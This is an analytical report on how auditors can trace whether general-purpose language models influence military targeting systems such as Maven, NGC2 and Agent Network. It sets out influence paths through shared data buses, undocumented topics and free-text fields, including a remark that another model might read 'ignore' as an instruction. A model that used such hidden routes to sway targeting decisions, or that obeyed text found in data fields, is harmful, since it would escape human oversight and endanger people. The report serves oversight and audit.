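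Logic deserves the closest attention from an auditor. In the commercial version, customers can connect a Logic function to an automation that watches for a condition and then edits data, either immediately or after a person approves. A unit could use this to assign a priority to each new detection as it arrives, which would create an influence path if the target list used that priority. There is no public information about whether any unit has built such a path in Maven.

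A Palantir blog post of March 2026, which CSIS summarises, gives two examples of how detections reach a language model. In one, an outside AI system detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and AIP agents let users ask about them in ordinary language. In the other, detections from drone sensors went into Maven and then to an AIP agent, which recommended possible next steps.

The outside detector does not need any code that calls a language model, because Maven collects its output and AIP supplies the model. In the second example, the agent went beyond summarising and recommended what to do. It is unclear from the summary whether the recommendation only appeared on a screen or also entered a field that other software reads. An auditor would need to know this before deciding whether the system was narrow for a given function. The post also promoted Maven's ability to work with other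 companies' products, so it is better evidence of what the platform can do than of what units do with it.

People outside Palantir can also create these links. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 and said its applications would include large language models, DefenseScoop reported. According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, the alliance connected 15 other systems in less than a year. Military users had built nearly 50 new applications, and Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, expected hundreds of people to be building software on the platform by the end of 2026. A Pentagon task force also joins American units in the field and builds AI tools with them on platforms including Maven, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

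Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven also had more than 50,000 users (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). His position makes this figure more reliable than the roughly 80,000 that CSIS inferred from Palantir's claims about growth. Even with the lower number of users, a diagram of Maven as Palantir delivered it would leave out much of what an auditor needs to examine.

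The consequences of a link depend partly on how much of the later process is automated. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reported for the defence publication Janes that parts of the platform behind Maven can be automated to the point where a person only approves the target, and the system then completes the connection from sensor to weapon. The report is based on conversations with Palantir representatives and does not show that a language model is involved. But if a model did help to choose or describe the target, the approval might be the last chance to catch its mistake.

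### Whether Claude was an add-on

Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions before the 2026 order to remove it, and analysts disagree about how much Maven depended on it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude was an add-on. Maven's software for combining data and assessing strike damage predates large language models, and AIP offered other AI models before Claude reached classified networks. The article also cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who said Claude helped synchronise Maven's other parts but did not directly recommend targets.

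Forecast International's *AI in Iran* makes the same case at greater length. It concludes that Maven could presumably run without Claude, though its operators would have to do more steps by hand. It calls its own picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative" and does not explain how Claude synchronised anything.

An earlier exercise supports the add-on view. In 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with only about 20, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Palantir didn't announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so at least most of that gain must have come from something other than Claude.

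The evidence that Claude was deeply integrated comes largely from people who had to deal with the connection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily activate other models. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of Maven, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Sean Batir, formerly the agency's chief technology officer for Maven, told her that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

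These statements do not show that Maven would have stopped without Claude. Michael was explaining how hard it is to get any model approved and working on a classified network, not how hard it is to rewrite Maven. That difficulty also explains how Palantir could claim that its software works with many models while the Pentagon relied on one. The coordinating layer may have made it easy to select another model, but few others were available on the classified network. Karp's word "integrated" could describe either a deep connection or a shallow one.

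The add-on view seems right about Maven's core, which worked before Claude was added. But whether the military could remove Claude matters little for an audit. The maintenance model in the counter-drone battery was also an add-on, and it still affected the gunner's list. If Claude helped develop courses of action, as Batir's description suggests, it could have influenced which strike a commander chose without naming a target. The public evidence makes that kind of influence plausible but does not establish that Claude's output changed the ranking of targets or weapons inside the software.

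### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force tested battle-management software in 2025 in experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first. American and Canadian staff worked through one combat scenario without AI and a similar one with AI tools that programmers had built during the event. According to the Air Force's initial analysis, the staff made decisions seven times faster with the tools and produced three times as many valid solutions. An officer said the machines made errors at about the same rate as people.

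The tools were built on what the Air Force calls its Transformational Model. An official described it as a way of defining the decisions that transform a battlefield, such as turning a tank into rubble, but Breaking Defense calls it an AI and reports that it uses agents. An auditor could not tell from these descriptions whether a language model was involved.

In the second experiment, six industry teams and one Air Force team built software to match weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a Space Force general who took part as saying that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

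The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports a larger advantage, with 30 times as many options as the human-only teams produced. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

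These details do not show what kind of AI the companies used. "Hallucination", the word in The War Zone's headline, usually refers to a language model making things up, but an ordinary planning program would make the same mistake about clouds if its developers had left out the weather. Thousands of solutions an hour and a simple fix to an algorithm look more like conventional planning software, but a language model that used such software as a tool could produce the same results.

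In the third experiment, the best of several AI tools produced courses of action faster and with fewer errors than military planners, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* says the experiment took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Companies could have used commercial language models more easily there than on a classified network, but neither account shows that they did. A company that had used one would have to switch to an approved model before moving its tool to a classified network, and the earlier test results might not hold for the new model.

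DefenseScoop reported that vendors often sat beside the battle managers during a DASH experiment and used the managers' comments to improve the tools. These changes also make the final software hard to reconstruct from public accounts. An auditor would need the version from the final trial and any prompts and model settings it used.

### The 2026 targeting agents

The evidence of general-purpose models is stronger for Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled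 Battle Management* reports that predictive targeting would be one of the first uses.

The announcement credits the country's "most capable and established frontier AI companies". Those companies are known for general-purpose models, so at least one of the agents probably uses one. The announcement also names Palantir, for the command software underlying Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company that supplies technology for coordinating AI. But it does not name any model or specify which company's software routes requests.

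The Department of War says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This assurance is about autonomy, and the agents still prepare the commander's options. A supplier might therefore be able to call the system narrow for the function "order a strike", but probably not for "decide which strikes the commander considers".

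The announcement omits several facts an auditor would need. It does not state whether the agents' options appear only on a screen or also go into Maven's data, where other programs could use them. It also does not state whether the agents can edit that data without a person's approval, or who can change the models the agents use.

The Pentagon may have trouble answering such questions even for its own auditors. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. The GenAI.mil platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents by May, according to Stanley. Most of them probably have nothing to do with targeting, but an auditor would need a reliable inventory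 to find the ones that do.

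## Shared data: links that no component calls

A program that calls another directly has to know how to reach it, so direct calls leave an address, a key or a list of tools in code or settings. Many command systems also exchange information through a shared data layer, a message bus or common data store that many applications use without calling one another. A language model on that layer can change what a classifier's users see even if the classifier's engineers don't know the model is there.

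### How publish-and-subscribe works

In publish-and-subscribe exchange, programs post messages under named topics, and other programs subscribe to receive everything posted under a topic. Software called a broker usually keeps the list of subscriptions and delivers the messages. Some designs have no broker, and programs discover each other's topics automatically, so an auditor has no single list to read.

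Suppose the counter-drone battery's classifier identifies track 17 as a drone with 62% confidence and posts this, with a position and time, to the topic "detections". The gunner's display, the ranking software and a program that records everything subscribe to that topic, and any other authorised program could too. The classifier's code contains no list of subscribers, and the display needs only the topic's name, so the army could replace the classifier with another company's without changing the display.

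Now a headquarters adds a language model that subscribes to "detections", the radio log and the airspace schedule. Nothing in the classifier's code refers to this model. The schedule shows a friendly survey drone in that area at that hour, so the model posts to the topic "assessments" that track 17 is probably friendly. The display combines everything it receives about a track, so the red icon turns grey and the gunner moves on. If the model was reading yesterday's schedule, the gunner has ignored a hostile drone.

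The model could have a larger effect if it had permission to post to "detections". A display that shows the latest record for each track would then show the model's label as if it came from the classifier. The model could also affect which images the classifier receives. If the program that steers the cameras reads "assessments", the model's output influences where camera four points, and the classifier cannot label a drone that arrives outside that camera's view.

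The model can also influence the classifier more slowly, through training. If engineers retrain the classifier on recorded data that includes the model's corrections, the classifier will learn from them. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a plan to let developers and soldiers fine-tune AI models "at the edge", meaning in the field. The plan does not imply that a language model would label the training data, but an auditor should ask where the labels come from and whether anyone repeats the acceptance test after retraining.

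A shared data store creates the same kinds of links with a delay. A model might write a note in March that the ranking software first reads in June, after somebody has switched the model off. The auditor therefore has to look for what a model has written as well as for the model itself.

Most of the evidence is in the broker's register, the permission settings and the message logs. Some entries in the register can be misleading. A wildcard subscription covers every topic, including topics created later. A bridge, which is a program that copies messages to another bus, appears as one subscriber even if a hundred programs read the copies.

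### Fewer interfaces, just as many routes

In a system of 40 applications, each could send data to 39 others, which makes 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible one-way pairs. Engineers who connected every pair directly would have to document an interface for each. With a bus, each application needs one interface for posting data and one for reading it, or about 80 in all. A forty-first application would add 80 possible pairs but only two interfaces.

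Reading 80 descriptions is far less work than reading 1,560, but the bus does not reduce the number of possible routes. If every application may read and post to every topic, all 1,560 pairs are open. A language model inside any of the 40 applications can then take data from the other 39 and send its output to all of them. When engineers had to build each connection separately, most pairs had none because nobody had a reason to pay for one. An open bus removes those gaps, which an auditor could previously rely on.

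Permissions can limit which applications influence each other through shared data. If each of 40 applications reads five topics and posts to two, the permission list has 280 entries. One person could check them all and use them to compute which applications can reach which others. If there is no such list, or if it gives every application access to every topic, the auditor has to assume that any application can influence any other.

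### What different message formats let through

A fixed-format message always has the same few fields. *CoT Domain Model* documents one example, Cursor on Target, which systems use to exchange the "what", "when" and "where" of moving objects. A tester can try every possible message if there are few enough, as with typed replies to a direct call. Three labels and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 make 303 combinations. But a position accurate to one metre inside a ten-kilometre square has 100 million possible values, and one wrong value could show a tank column in a village.

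A typed schema defines many kinds of message and specifies what each field may contain. The Universal Command and Control Interface, or UCI, is an American standard of this type. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)* (2024) describes it as a set of messages for mission-level, machine-to-machine control of airborne systems. The government owns the standard, and Open Arsenal's *open-arsenal/uci* (2026) provides version 2.5, released in January 2026. According to Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*, the standard now also covers land, sea, space and cyberspace, and includes message definitions, interaction patterns and rules for designing the schema.

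Software that enforces a schema can reject a message with a missing field or an undefined label. In the battery, this would limit the language model to messages like "track 17, friendly, 70%". But UCI covers commands as well as reports, so some valid messages presumably direct a sensor or vehicle. A model with permission to post those messages could do much more than mislabel a track while still following the schema.

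A free-text field, such as a remarks box, can carry almost any message. The model could write "Survey drone, confirmed with engineers, ignore", and an officer might well believe it. Another language model that reads the field might treat "ignore" as an instruction. A single free-text field can therefore undo much of the benefit of an otherwise strict schema. An auditor should list every field that accepts free text, then check which programs read it and which screens show it, because a field that no program or person reads is harmless.

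Even a very strict format only limits what a model can output. Like the form of a reply to a direct call, it does not show whether a model produced the value. A schema can require the sender's name, but the name does not show how the sender produced the value.

### Provenance labels and write permissions

A provenance label records which program and version produced a value, and from which inputs. The battery's display could then show "friendly, from a language model using the airspace schedule", and the gunner could decide how much to trust it. The ranking software could ignore every value with a general-purpose model in its history.

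This works only if every program passes on the history. Suppose a fusion program, which merges reports from several sources, combines the model's assessment with radar data and posts the result under its own name. Unless the fusion program also lists its inputs, every program that reads the result will treat it as ordinary sensor data.

A label also depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever wrote the program. A digital signature can prove that a message came from the airspace tool's account and that nobody altered it on the way. To find out whether the tool used a language model, the auditor would still have to read the tool's code or watch its network traffic.

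With per-topic write permissions, the broker refuses a message from any account that lacks permission to post to that topic, regardless of what the program declares about itself. If only the classifier's account may post to "detections", the language model cannot post its own label there as if it came from the classifier. A tester can check this quickly by posting from the model's account and confirming that the broker refuses the message. The check is of little use if several programs share an account.

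Write permissions have to hold at every step in the chain. Even if the battery's engineers bar the ranking software from reading "assessments", a third program might read that topic and post a summary to one that the ranking software does read. The maintenance notes reached the gunner's list in much the same way. Permissions are the stronger safeguard where engineers can keep all model output off a topic, but labels are more useful where a topic should carry both model output and sensor data.

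### The American preference for modular systems

US law pushes military programmes towards designs that make new connections easy. Section 4401 of Title 10 of the US Code requires major programmes that passed certain approval stages after 1 January 2019 to use a "modular open system approach" as far as practicable. The same requirement applies to other acquisition programmes. Under the definition in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a modular system has defined interfaces between parts that the government can add, remove or replace throughout the system's life.

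The documentation that comes with this approach helps auditors. Interfaces must either follow a widely supported standard or come with machine-readable descriptions of how values pass between parts and an explanation of what each field does. A 2021 provision attached to the section also directs the Pentagon to make each weapon programme identify its modules, the information they should exchange and the purpose of the exchange, such as fire control. Each programme must specify a "default configuration" of which modules should communicate, including modules that belong to other weapons. With those records, an auditor would have much of the declared architecture, meaning the system as its documents describe it, before opening any code.

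Another record worth requesting is the responsible official's written determination that a major programme's main interfaces are clearly defined. Under Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 10*, the programme cannot receive Milestone B approval, which starts full development, without this determination.

But these documents can be complete without revealing whether a language model produces the values they describe.

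The same modularity makes it easier to add a language model. The Defense Acquisition University trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, and its guidance, *Modular Design*, recommends loosely coupled modules that engineers can separate and rearrange, including modules from outside the programme. One stated purpose of the 2021 provision is to generate "diverse and recomposable kill chains". Congress therefore expected the military to change the default configuration, and an audit of that configuration could be out of date as soon as a unit rearranged the parts.

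The law clearly helps an auditor who can return after each change. An auditor who gets only one visit might prefer an old, closed, poorly documented system, because nobody could add much to it afterwards.

War on the Rocks reports that the 2026 defence act strengthened the definition by requiring non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces. But the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions* show only a changed cross-reference in section 4401, so any new duty would have to be elsewhere in the law.

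### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is building a very large shared data layer in its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) programme. According to Breaking Defense, intelligence, artillery and other functions used to have their own systems that did not communicate. NGC2 turns them into applications on one backbone. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes a $99.6 million agreement with Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, and its partners. The companies had 11 months to deliver a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Lockheed Martin led a parallel version for the 25th Infantry Division.

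In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry together carry data between the field and the cloud. The software company Raft supplies registries of the available data and services, which would be an obvious place for an auditor to start.

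*Army Modernization* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides NGC2 into four layers: applications, data, infrastructure and transport. The data layer is a common source for applications "to consume and publish information". GAO also reports that this layer should share information through analytic, artificial intelligence or machine-learning services. Some of the AI may therefore be in the data layer itself, so an auditor needs to examine that layer as well as the applications that use it.

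Neither Army announcement names a language model. Palantir's commercial Foundry connects to such models through AIP, the coordinating layer that also serves Maven's agents, so engineers could probably add one to NGC2 fairly easily. The announcements do not show whether anyone has.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported that NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors by August 2026, so the 1,560 possible pairs are a realistic minimum for the programme. Because vendors outnumber applications, an auditor may have to question several companies about one piece of software.

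### The memo of September 2025

Seven weeks after the Army announced the prototype award, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy could gain lasting access unnoticed (Reuters, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*). Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

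Chiulli was looking for security weaknesses, but several of the findings would also have prevented an auditor from ruling out a language model. The most serious for this purpose was that the platform hosted third-party applications the Army had not assessed. Any of them could have called a language model or contained a small one. For that reason alone, an auditor could not have certified the platform as narrow without getting the code or testing the applications directly.

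Chiulli also found that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The finding was about people, but programs often run with the permissions of whoever starts them, as Palantir's function tools do. A model behind one user's chat window might have been able to read everything on the platform, so an auditor could not have used access restrictions to rule out any application. The press accounts do not specify where on the platform users could write data. An auditor would have needed to know this to decide whether a model's output could reach a target list, for example.

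According to the memo, users' actions were not logged. An auditor could still have traced possible paths from code and settings, but could not have checked whether anyone had given data to a model or posted its answer. The auditor also could not have used logs to find paths that the documents omit. Logs would not have proved that a path was absent, though, because an unused path leaves no entries.

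The vulnerability counts would have mattered much less, because a security flaw is not evidence of a link to a language model. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

None of the reported findings is evidence that the prototype contained a language model. An auditor who examined it that September would have had to report that nobody could tell whether it did.

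Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and mitigate the vulnerabilities. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Garciga credited streamlined cybersecurity procedures for the quick response. It is plausible that such a young prototype had gaps that its developers could close quickly. But in their replies, Anduril and Garciga did not explain who could now read which data, or which applications the Army had since examined, and an auditor would have needed to know both.

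Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Even if this is true, it leaves most of the memo unanswered, because it does not cover other companies' applications. Excessive access and missing logs can also result from how an integrator sets up a sound platform.

### The position in 2026

The Army now appears to have dealt with much of the problem of unassessed applications. Joseph Welch, who oversees its command-and-control modernisation, told reporters that every application undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. According to Axios, the Army also excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it. This suggests the Army can now see more of what its software does,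 but not whether the logs cover individual users.

There is less evidence about access. GAO lists managing security and access among the functions that the data layer's analytic services should support, but this is an Army requirement, not a test result. GAO also found that the data and application layers follow a faster route for buying software, with its own planning and execution phases, so an auditor may not find a Milestone B determination for them.

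The Army's reviews of new applications are mainly about security, so they may not cover authorised links to language models. The Army could cover these links by asking each vendor whether the application, or any service it relies on, exchanges data with a general-purpose model, and which topics the application will post to. Raft's registries could store the vendors' answers, and reviewers could compare those answers with the code they already scan.

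The number of applications will keep growing. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the contract's first task is to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. Anduril says the common layer lets the Army add systems without rebuilding the architecture each time. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army will pay nine companies $93.6 million over one year to build more applications for the layer. If each company added one to the original 40, the number of possible one-way pairs would rise from 1,560 to 2,352.

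Divisions will not all have the same applications either, because Anduril and Lockheed Martin each tailor applications and algorithms to the division they support. "Nothing is one-size-fits-all", an Anduril executive said in DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that soldiers tried more than 90 technologies in the July 2026 field test and that officials did not name the ones they would drop. An auditor who found no influence path in the 4th Infantry Division's system could not assume the same of the 25th's, even though both use the same data layer.

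## How an architecture review traces the links

An architecture review is an examination of a system's parts, interfaces and data flows, from documents, code and configuration files. Reviewers who want to know whether a general-purpose model can influence a military function can work through seven steps:

1. Fix the system boundary and name the function of concern.
2. Collect the documents that describe the interfaces.
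3. List every model, outside service and credential.
4. Draw the parts and data flows as a directed graph, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows.
5. Trace backward from the function to everything that can influence it.
6. Compare the declared architecture with the as-built architecture, meaning the system as engineers actually installed and configured it.
7. Report every influence path, and every part that the reviewers could not examine.

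### The battery and its function

A larger version of the invented counter-drone battery has ten parts. It keeps the camera, classifier, gunner's display, airspace schedule and message bus, and adds a radar. Track-fusion software merges the camera and radar reports into one track per object and marks each track hostile, unknown or friendly. A battle-management application ranks the tracks for the gunner. Officers do paperwork with a staff assistant, an application with a chat window. The assistant relies on the tenth part, a language model on a server at brigade headquarters.

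The supplier might draw the system boundary around the nine parts on the battery's vehicles, because the server belongs to the brigade. The reviewers can accept that boundary, but their graph has to include any outside part that exchanges data with the battery, directly or through other parts.

The function of concern here is "decide the order in which tracks reach the gunner". If the buyer cared about "choose which drone to shoot at", the reviewers would also have to include the gunner and anyone who advises the gunner, such as a staff officer who has read the assistant's summary. The buyer and the supplier should agree in writing on the boundary and the function before anyone draws the graph. Otherwise, a supplier who dislikes the result can redefine the function to exclude the unwelcome path.

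### What the architecture diagrams include

A US programme may already have diagrams that follow the Department of Defense Architecture Framework (DoDAF), a common set of models for describing military systems. Three of its "systems views" are useful for tracing the links.

The SV-1, as defined in DoD's *Systems Viewpoint*, identifies systems, the items in them and their interconnections. It gives the reviewers most of their points and some of their arrows. But the rules in DoD (2015) leave the level of detail open, so one architect could draw the battery as ten boxes and another as a single box. The rules also exclude services from an SV-1, so a correct SV-1 can omit the brigade's language model if the brigade offers it as a service. The reviewers should therefore also ask for the services views. DoD's *SvcV-3a* describes one of these, a table summarising the interactions between systems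 and services.

An SV-1 may also show a system that nobody has built. *SV-1 Systems Interface Description*, on the US defence procurement reference site AcqNotes, points out that many designs could meet the same operational requirement. The reviewers need to know whether the diagram shows a proposal or the existing battery.

The SV-3 is a grid with systems along both sides and a mark where two of them are related. It can distinguish planned interfaces from existing ones. However, architects can include only relationships that other models already contain, so the grid cannot reveal a link that those models missed. The architects also choose which relationships to show, so an empty cell could mean either that two systems exchange nothing or that the architects left the exchange out.

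The SV-6 comes closest to a list of labelled arrows. According to DoD's *SV-6*, the table describes each flow between systems, including its content, format, timing, size and security. It also covers verbal orders, so it could record the staff officer's radio call to the gunner. But architects may leave out flows between functions of the same system. If the programme treats the battery as one system, the flow from the staff assistant to the airspace schedule need not appear. DoD does not prescribe the column headings, so a table may not show who may write the data or whether a person checks it, the two details reviewers want most.

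### What the security records include

Security authorisation produces a separate set of records. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the catalogue of controls used in the Risk Management Framework. Five of these controls should produce evidence about links.

| Control | What the records should give the reviewers | What the records can omit |
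|---|---|---|
| Information exchange (CA-3) | Exchanges with other systems, including cloud services and shared databases | A separate agreement, if one official authorises both systems; the security plans should then describe the interface |
| Internal connections (CA-9) | Connections between parts of the system, and the nature of the information | Individual connections, if the organisation approved a whole class of devices, such as tablets |
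| Information flow (AC-4) | Rules on where information may travel, sometimes with write permissions and human reviews | What the receiving program does with the information |
| Boundary protection (SC-7) | Settings of the devices that filter traffic at the boundary | Traffic that stays inside the boundary |
| Component inventory (CM-8) | Hardware and software in the system | Components that belong to another system, and all the arrows |

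The inventory is the record that a buyer is most likely to mistake for an answer. To avoid counting anything twice, NIST assigns centrally managed software to the system that hosts it, even when other systems use it. The language model therefore belongs in the brigade's inventory, and a correct inventory of the battery does not contain it. The catalogue still excludes components assigned to other systems in version 5.2.0, last modified in May 2026, which FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces. (FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services.)

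Even an inventory with all ten parts would show only which parts are present, not which parts can influence others. Two batteries could have identical inventories even though only one has fusion software that reads the airspace schedule. An error in the schedule could then hide a hostile drone from that battery but not from the other. Ten parts allow 10 × 9 = 90 possible arrows from one part to another, each present or absent, so the same inventory is consistent with 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) different graphs.

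CA-3(7), an optional addition to CA-3, requires an organisation to identify the exchanges that its partners have with further systems. If the brigade server passed difficult questions to a commercial model in the cloud, the battery's records should include that model under this control. Many programmes may not apply it, though. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party listing, includes CA-3 but not CA-3(7) among the controls for high-impact systems. Military systems may follow a different baseline, so the reviewers should ask which one applies.

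### Listing the models, services and credentials

The reviewers next list every model that the battery contains or uses and record what each one is built on, because they cannot tell this from the form of its replies. In this battery, the classifier is a narrow component, and the brigade's language model is the only general-purpose model.

Inventories can miss a model that is switched off. NIST warns that virtual machines, simulated computers on a shared server, are invisible to the network when not in use. Reviewers should ask for stored copies of the virtual machines as well as a scan of the running ones.

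The brigade's server has issued the battery one key, which the staff assistant holds, so only the assistant can call the model directly. The model can still influence the other programs, because they don't need a key to read what the assistant writes.

### Drawing the graph

Each arrow should point in the direction the data moves. A direct call therefore needs two arrows, one for the request and one for the reply, because the reply influences the program that made the request. Engineers often draw only the request arrow.

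Reviewers should trace the message bus one topic at a time, drawing an arrow from every program that is allowed to post to a topic to every program that reads it. If they draw the bus as a single point, every program that posts anything will seem able to influence every program that reads anything. Tracing by topic is valid only if the bus enforces its permissions. If it doesn't, the reviewers should draw the bus as a single point.

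The battery's documents give ten arrows:

| Arrow | Content | Who may write | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera → classifier | Video | Camera | None |
| Classifier → track fusion | Label, confidence, position | Classifier | None |
| Radar → track fusion | Position, speed | Radar | None |
| Airspace schedule → track fusion | Times and routes of friendly flights | Schedule | None |
| Track fusion → battle management | Tracks marked hostile, unknown or friendly | Track fusion | None |
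| Track fusion → staff assistant | The same tracks | Track fusion | None |
| Battle management → gunner's display | Ranked list | Battle management | None |
| Staff assistant → language model | Prompts | Assistant | None |
| Language model → staff assistant | Free text | Model server | None |
| Staff assistant → airspace schedule | Time and route of a friendly flight | Assistant, clerks | Clerk confirms each entry |

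Once the reviewers have found a path, they use the labels to judge it. The content of an arrow limits what kind of error can pass along it. Write permission shows who could cause the error and which setting an engineer would have to change to stop it. The last column shows whether anyone has a chance to catch it.

When a person checks an arrow, it is better to keep the arrow and report that its path includes a human check. The buyer can then decide whether the check is good enough. The clerk, with forty flights to confirm before breakfast, may approve a wrong time along with the rest. If the reviewers deleted every arrow that a person checks, their verdict would depend on how attentive that person was.

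### Tracing backward

The reviewers start a list with the part that performs the function, here the battle-management application. They add every part with an arrow into anything on the list, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The battery takes four rounds:

- The arrow into battle management adds track fusion.
- The arrows into track fusion add the classifier, the radar and the airspace schedule.
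- The arrows into those three add the camera and the staff assistant.
- The arrows into the staff assistant add the language model.

The result is an influence path from the language model through the staff assistant, the airspace schedule and track fusion to the battle-management application. Suppose a neighbouring unit emails a notice that its survey drone will cross the area between 09:00 and 09:10. The assistant uses the language model to extract the details, and the model writes 19:10 instead of 09:10. The clerk confirms the entry. For ten hours after the crossing was due to end, the fusion software still marks anything on that route as friendly, and the battle-management application puts it at the bottom of the gunner's list.

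The definition of function-level narrowness can now be written as a formula. Let *f* be the function, *A(f)* the set of parts that can reach it by following the arrows, including the part that performs it, and *G* the set of general-purpose models. The function is narrow when

*G* ∩ *A(f)* = ∅

In words, the two sets have no member in common. Here the language model is in both, so the function is not narrow.

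Tracing backward also saves work. The reviewers need to know only what enters each part they reach, so they never have to examine the gunner's display. They may also find a model that was missing from their list, which they could not do if they started from the models they already knew about. A computer can easily trace the links, even with thousands of arrows. Most of the effort goes into confirming that each arrow is real and that none is missing.

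The method can find paths that don't matter. It treats anything entering a part as able to affect everything leaving it, but the fusion software might use the schedule only to print a flight's name beside its track. To check, someone has to read the code, or put false flights into the schedule and see whether any track's marking changes. If the schedule can't affect any marking, the reviewers can split the fusion software into two points in the graph, one for markings and one for names, which removes the path. Reviewers therefore need to confirm that any path they find is a real link, but if the graph is complete and has no path, they can conclude that there is no link.

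### Comparing the documents with the installed system

The reviewers now compare their graph with the configuration files, permission settings and software on the battery itself. NIST's catalogue offers two starting points. The baseline configuration (CM-2) is an agreed specification that covers connections and network layout, and CM-8(6), an optional addition to the inventory, records approved departures from assessed settings. Either may omit a change that nobody reported.

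In the battery, the bus settings include a topic called "assessments" that a contractor created for a trial and no document mentions. The staff assistant posts a threat level for each track there, with a remark the language model has written. Only the assistant's account may post to the topic. The battle-management application subscribes to it and moves a track up or down the list whenever a message gives that track a threat level.

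That adds an eleventh arrow, directly from the staff assistant to the battle-management application. The new path is much more serious than the one through the schedule because it has no human check and lets the language model lower the priority of any track, not only those on a scheduled route.

The comparison can also reveal an arrow in the diagrams that has no matching connection in the battery. The reviewers should record it as inactive instead of deleting it, because an engineer might switch a de-activated interface back on in a few minutes. DoD suggests a similar practice for tables of interfaces between services, which can mark each interface as existing, planned, potential or de-activated. Reviewers need tests on live traffic to determine whether data moves along an active arrow.

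### Finding what to cut

An army that finds these paths will want to remove them with as little disruption as possible. In this battery, it can remove both by blocking one link, the language model's reply to the staff assistant, because both paths begin there, but doing so also makes the assistant useless.

If the officers want to keep the assistant, the reviewers can mark that arrow as fixed and look again. The two paths have no other arrow in common, so the reviewers need at least two cuts, and two are enough. In 1927 the mathematician Karl Menger proved the general rule that the smallest number of arrows that separates two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no arrow. The reviewers can therefore point to that many separate routes as proof that no smaller set of cuts exists.

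The smallest set may still be a bad choice. The only way to cut the direct path is to stop the assistant's messages from reaching the battle-management application. The path through the schedule can be cut in three places:

- Removing the arrow from track fusion to battle management would leave the gunner with no tracks at all.
- Removing the arrow from the schedule to track fusion would make the gunner more likely to shoot down a friendly survey drone.
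- Removing the assistant's permission to write to the schedule would mean that clerks have to type in the flights themselves.

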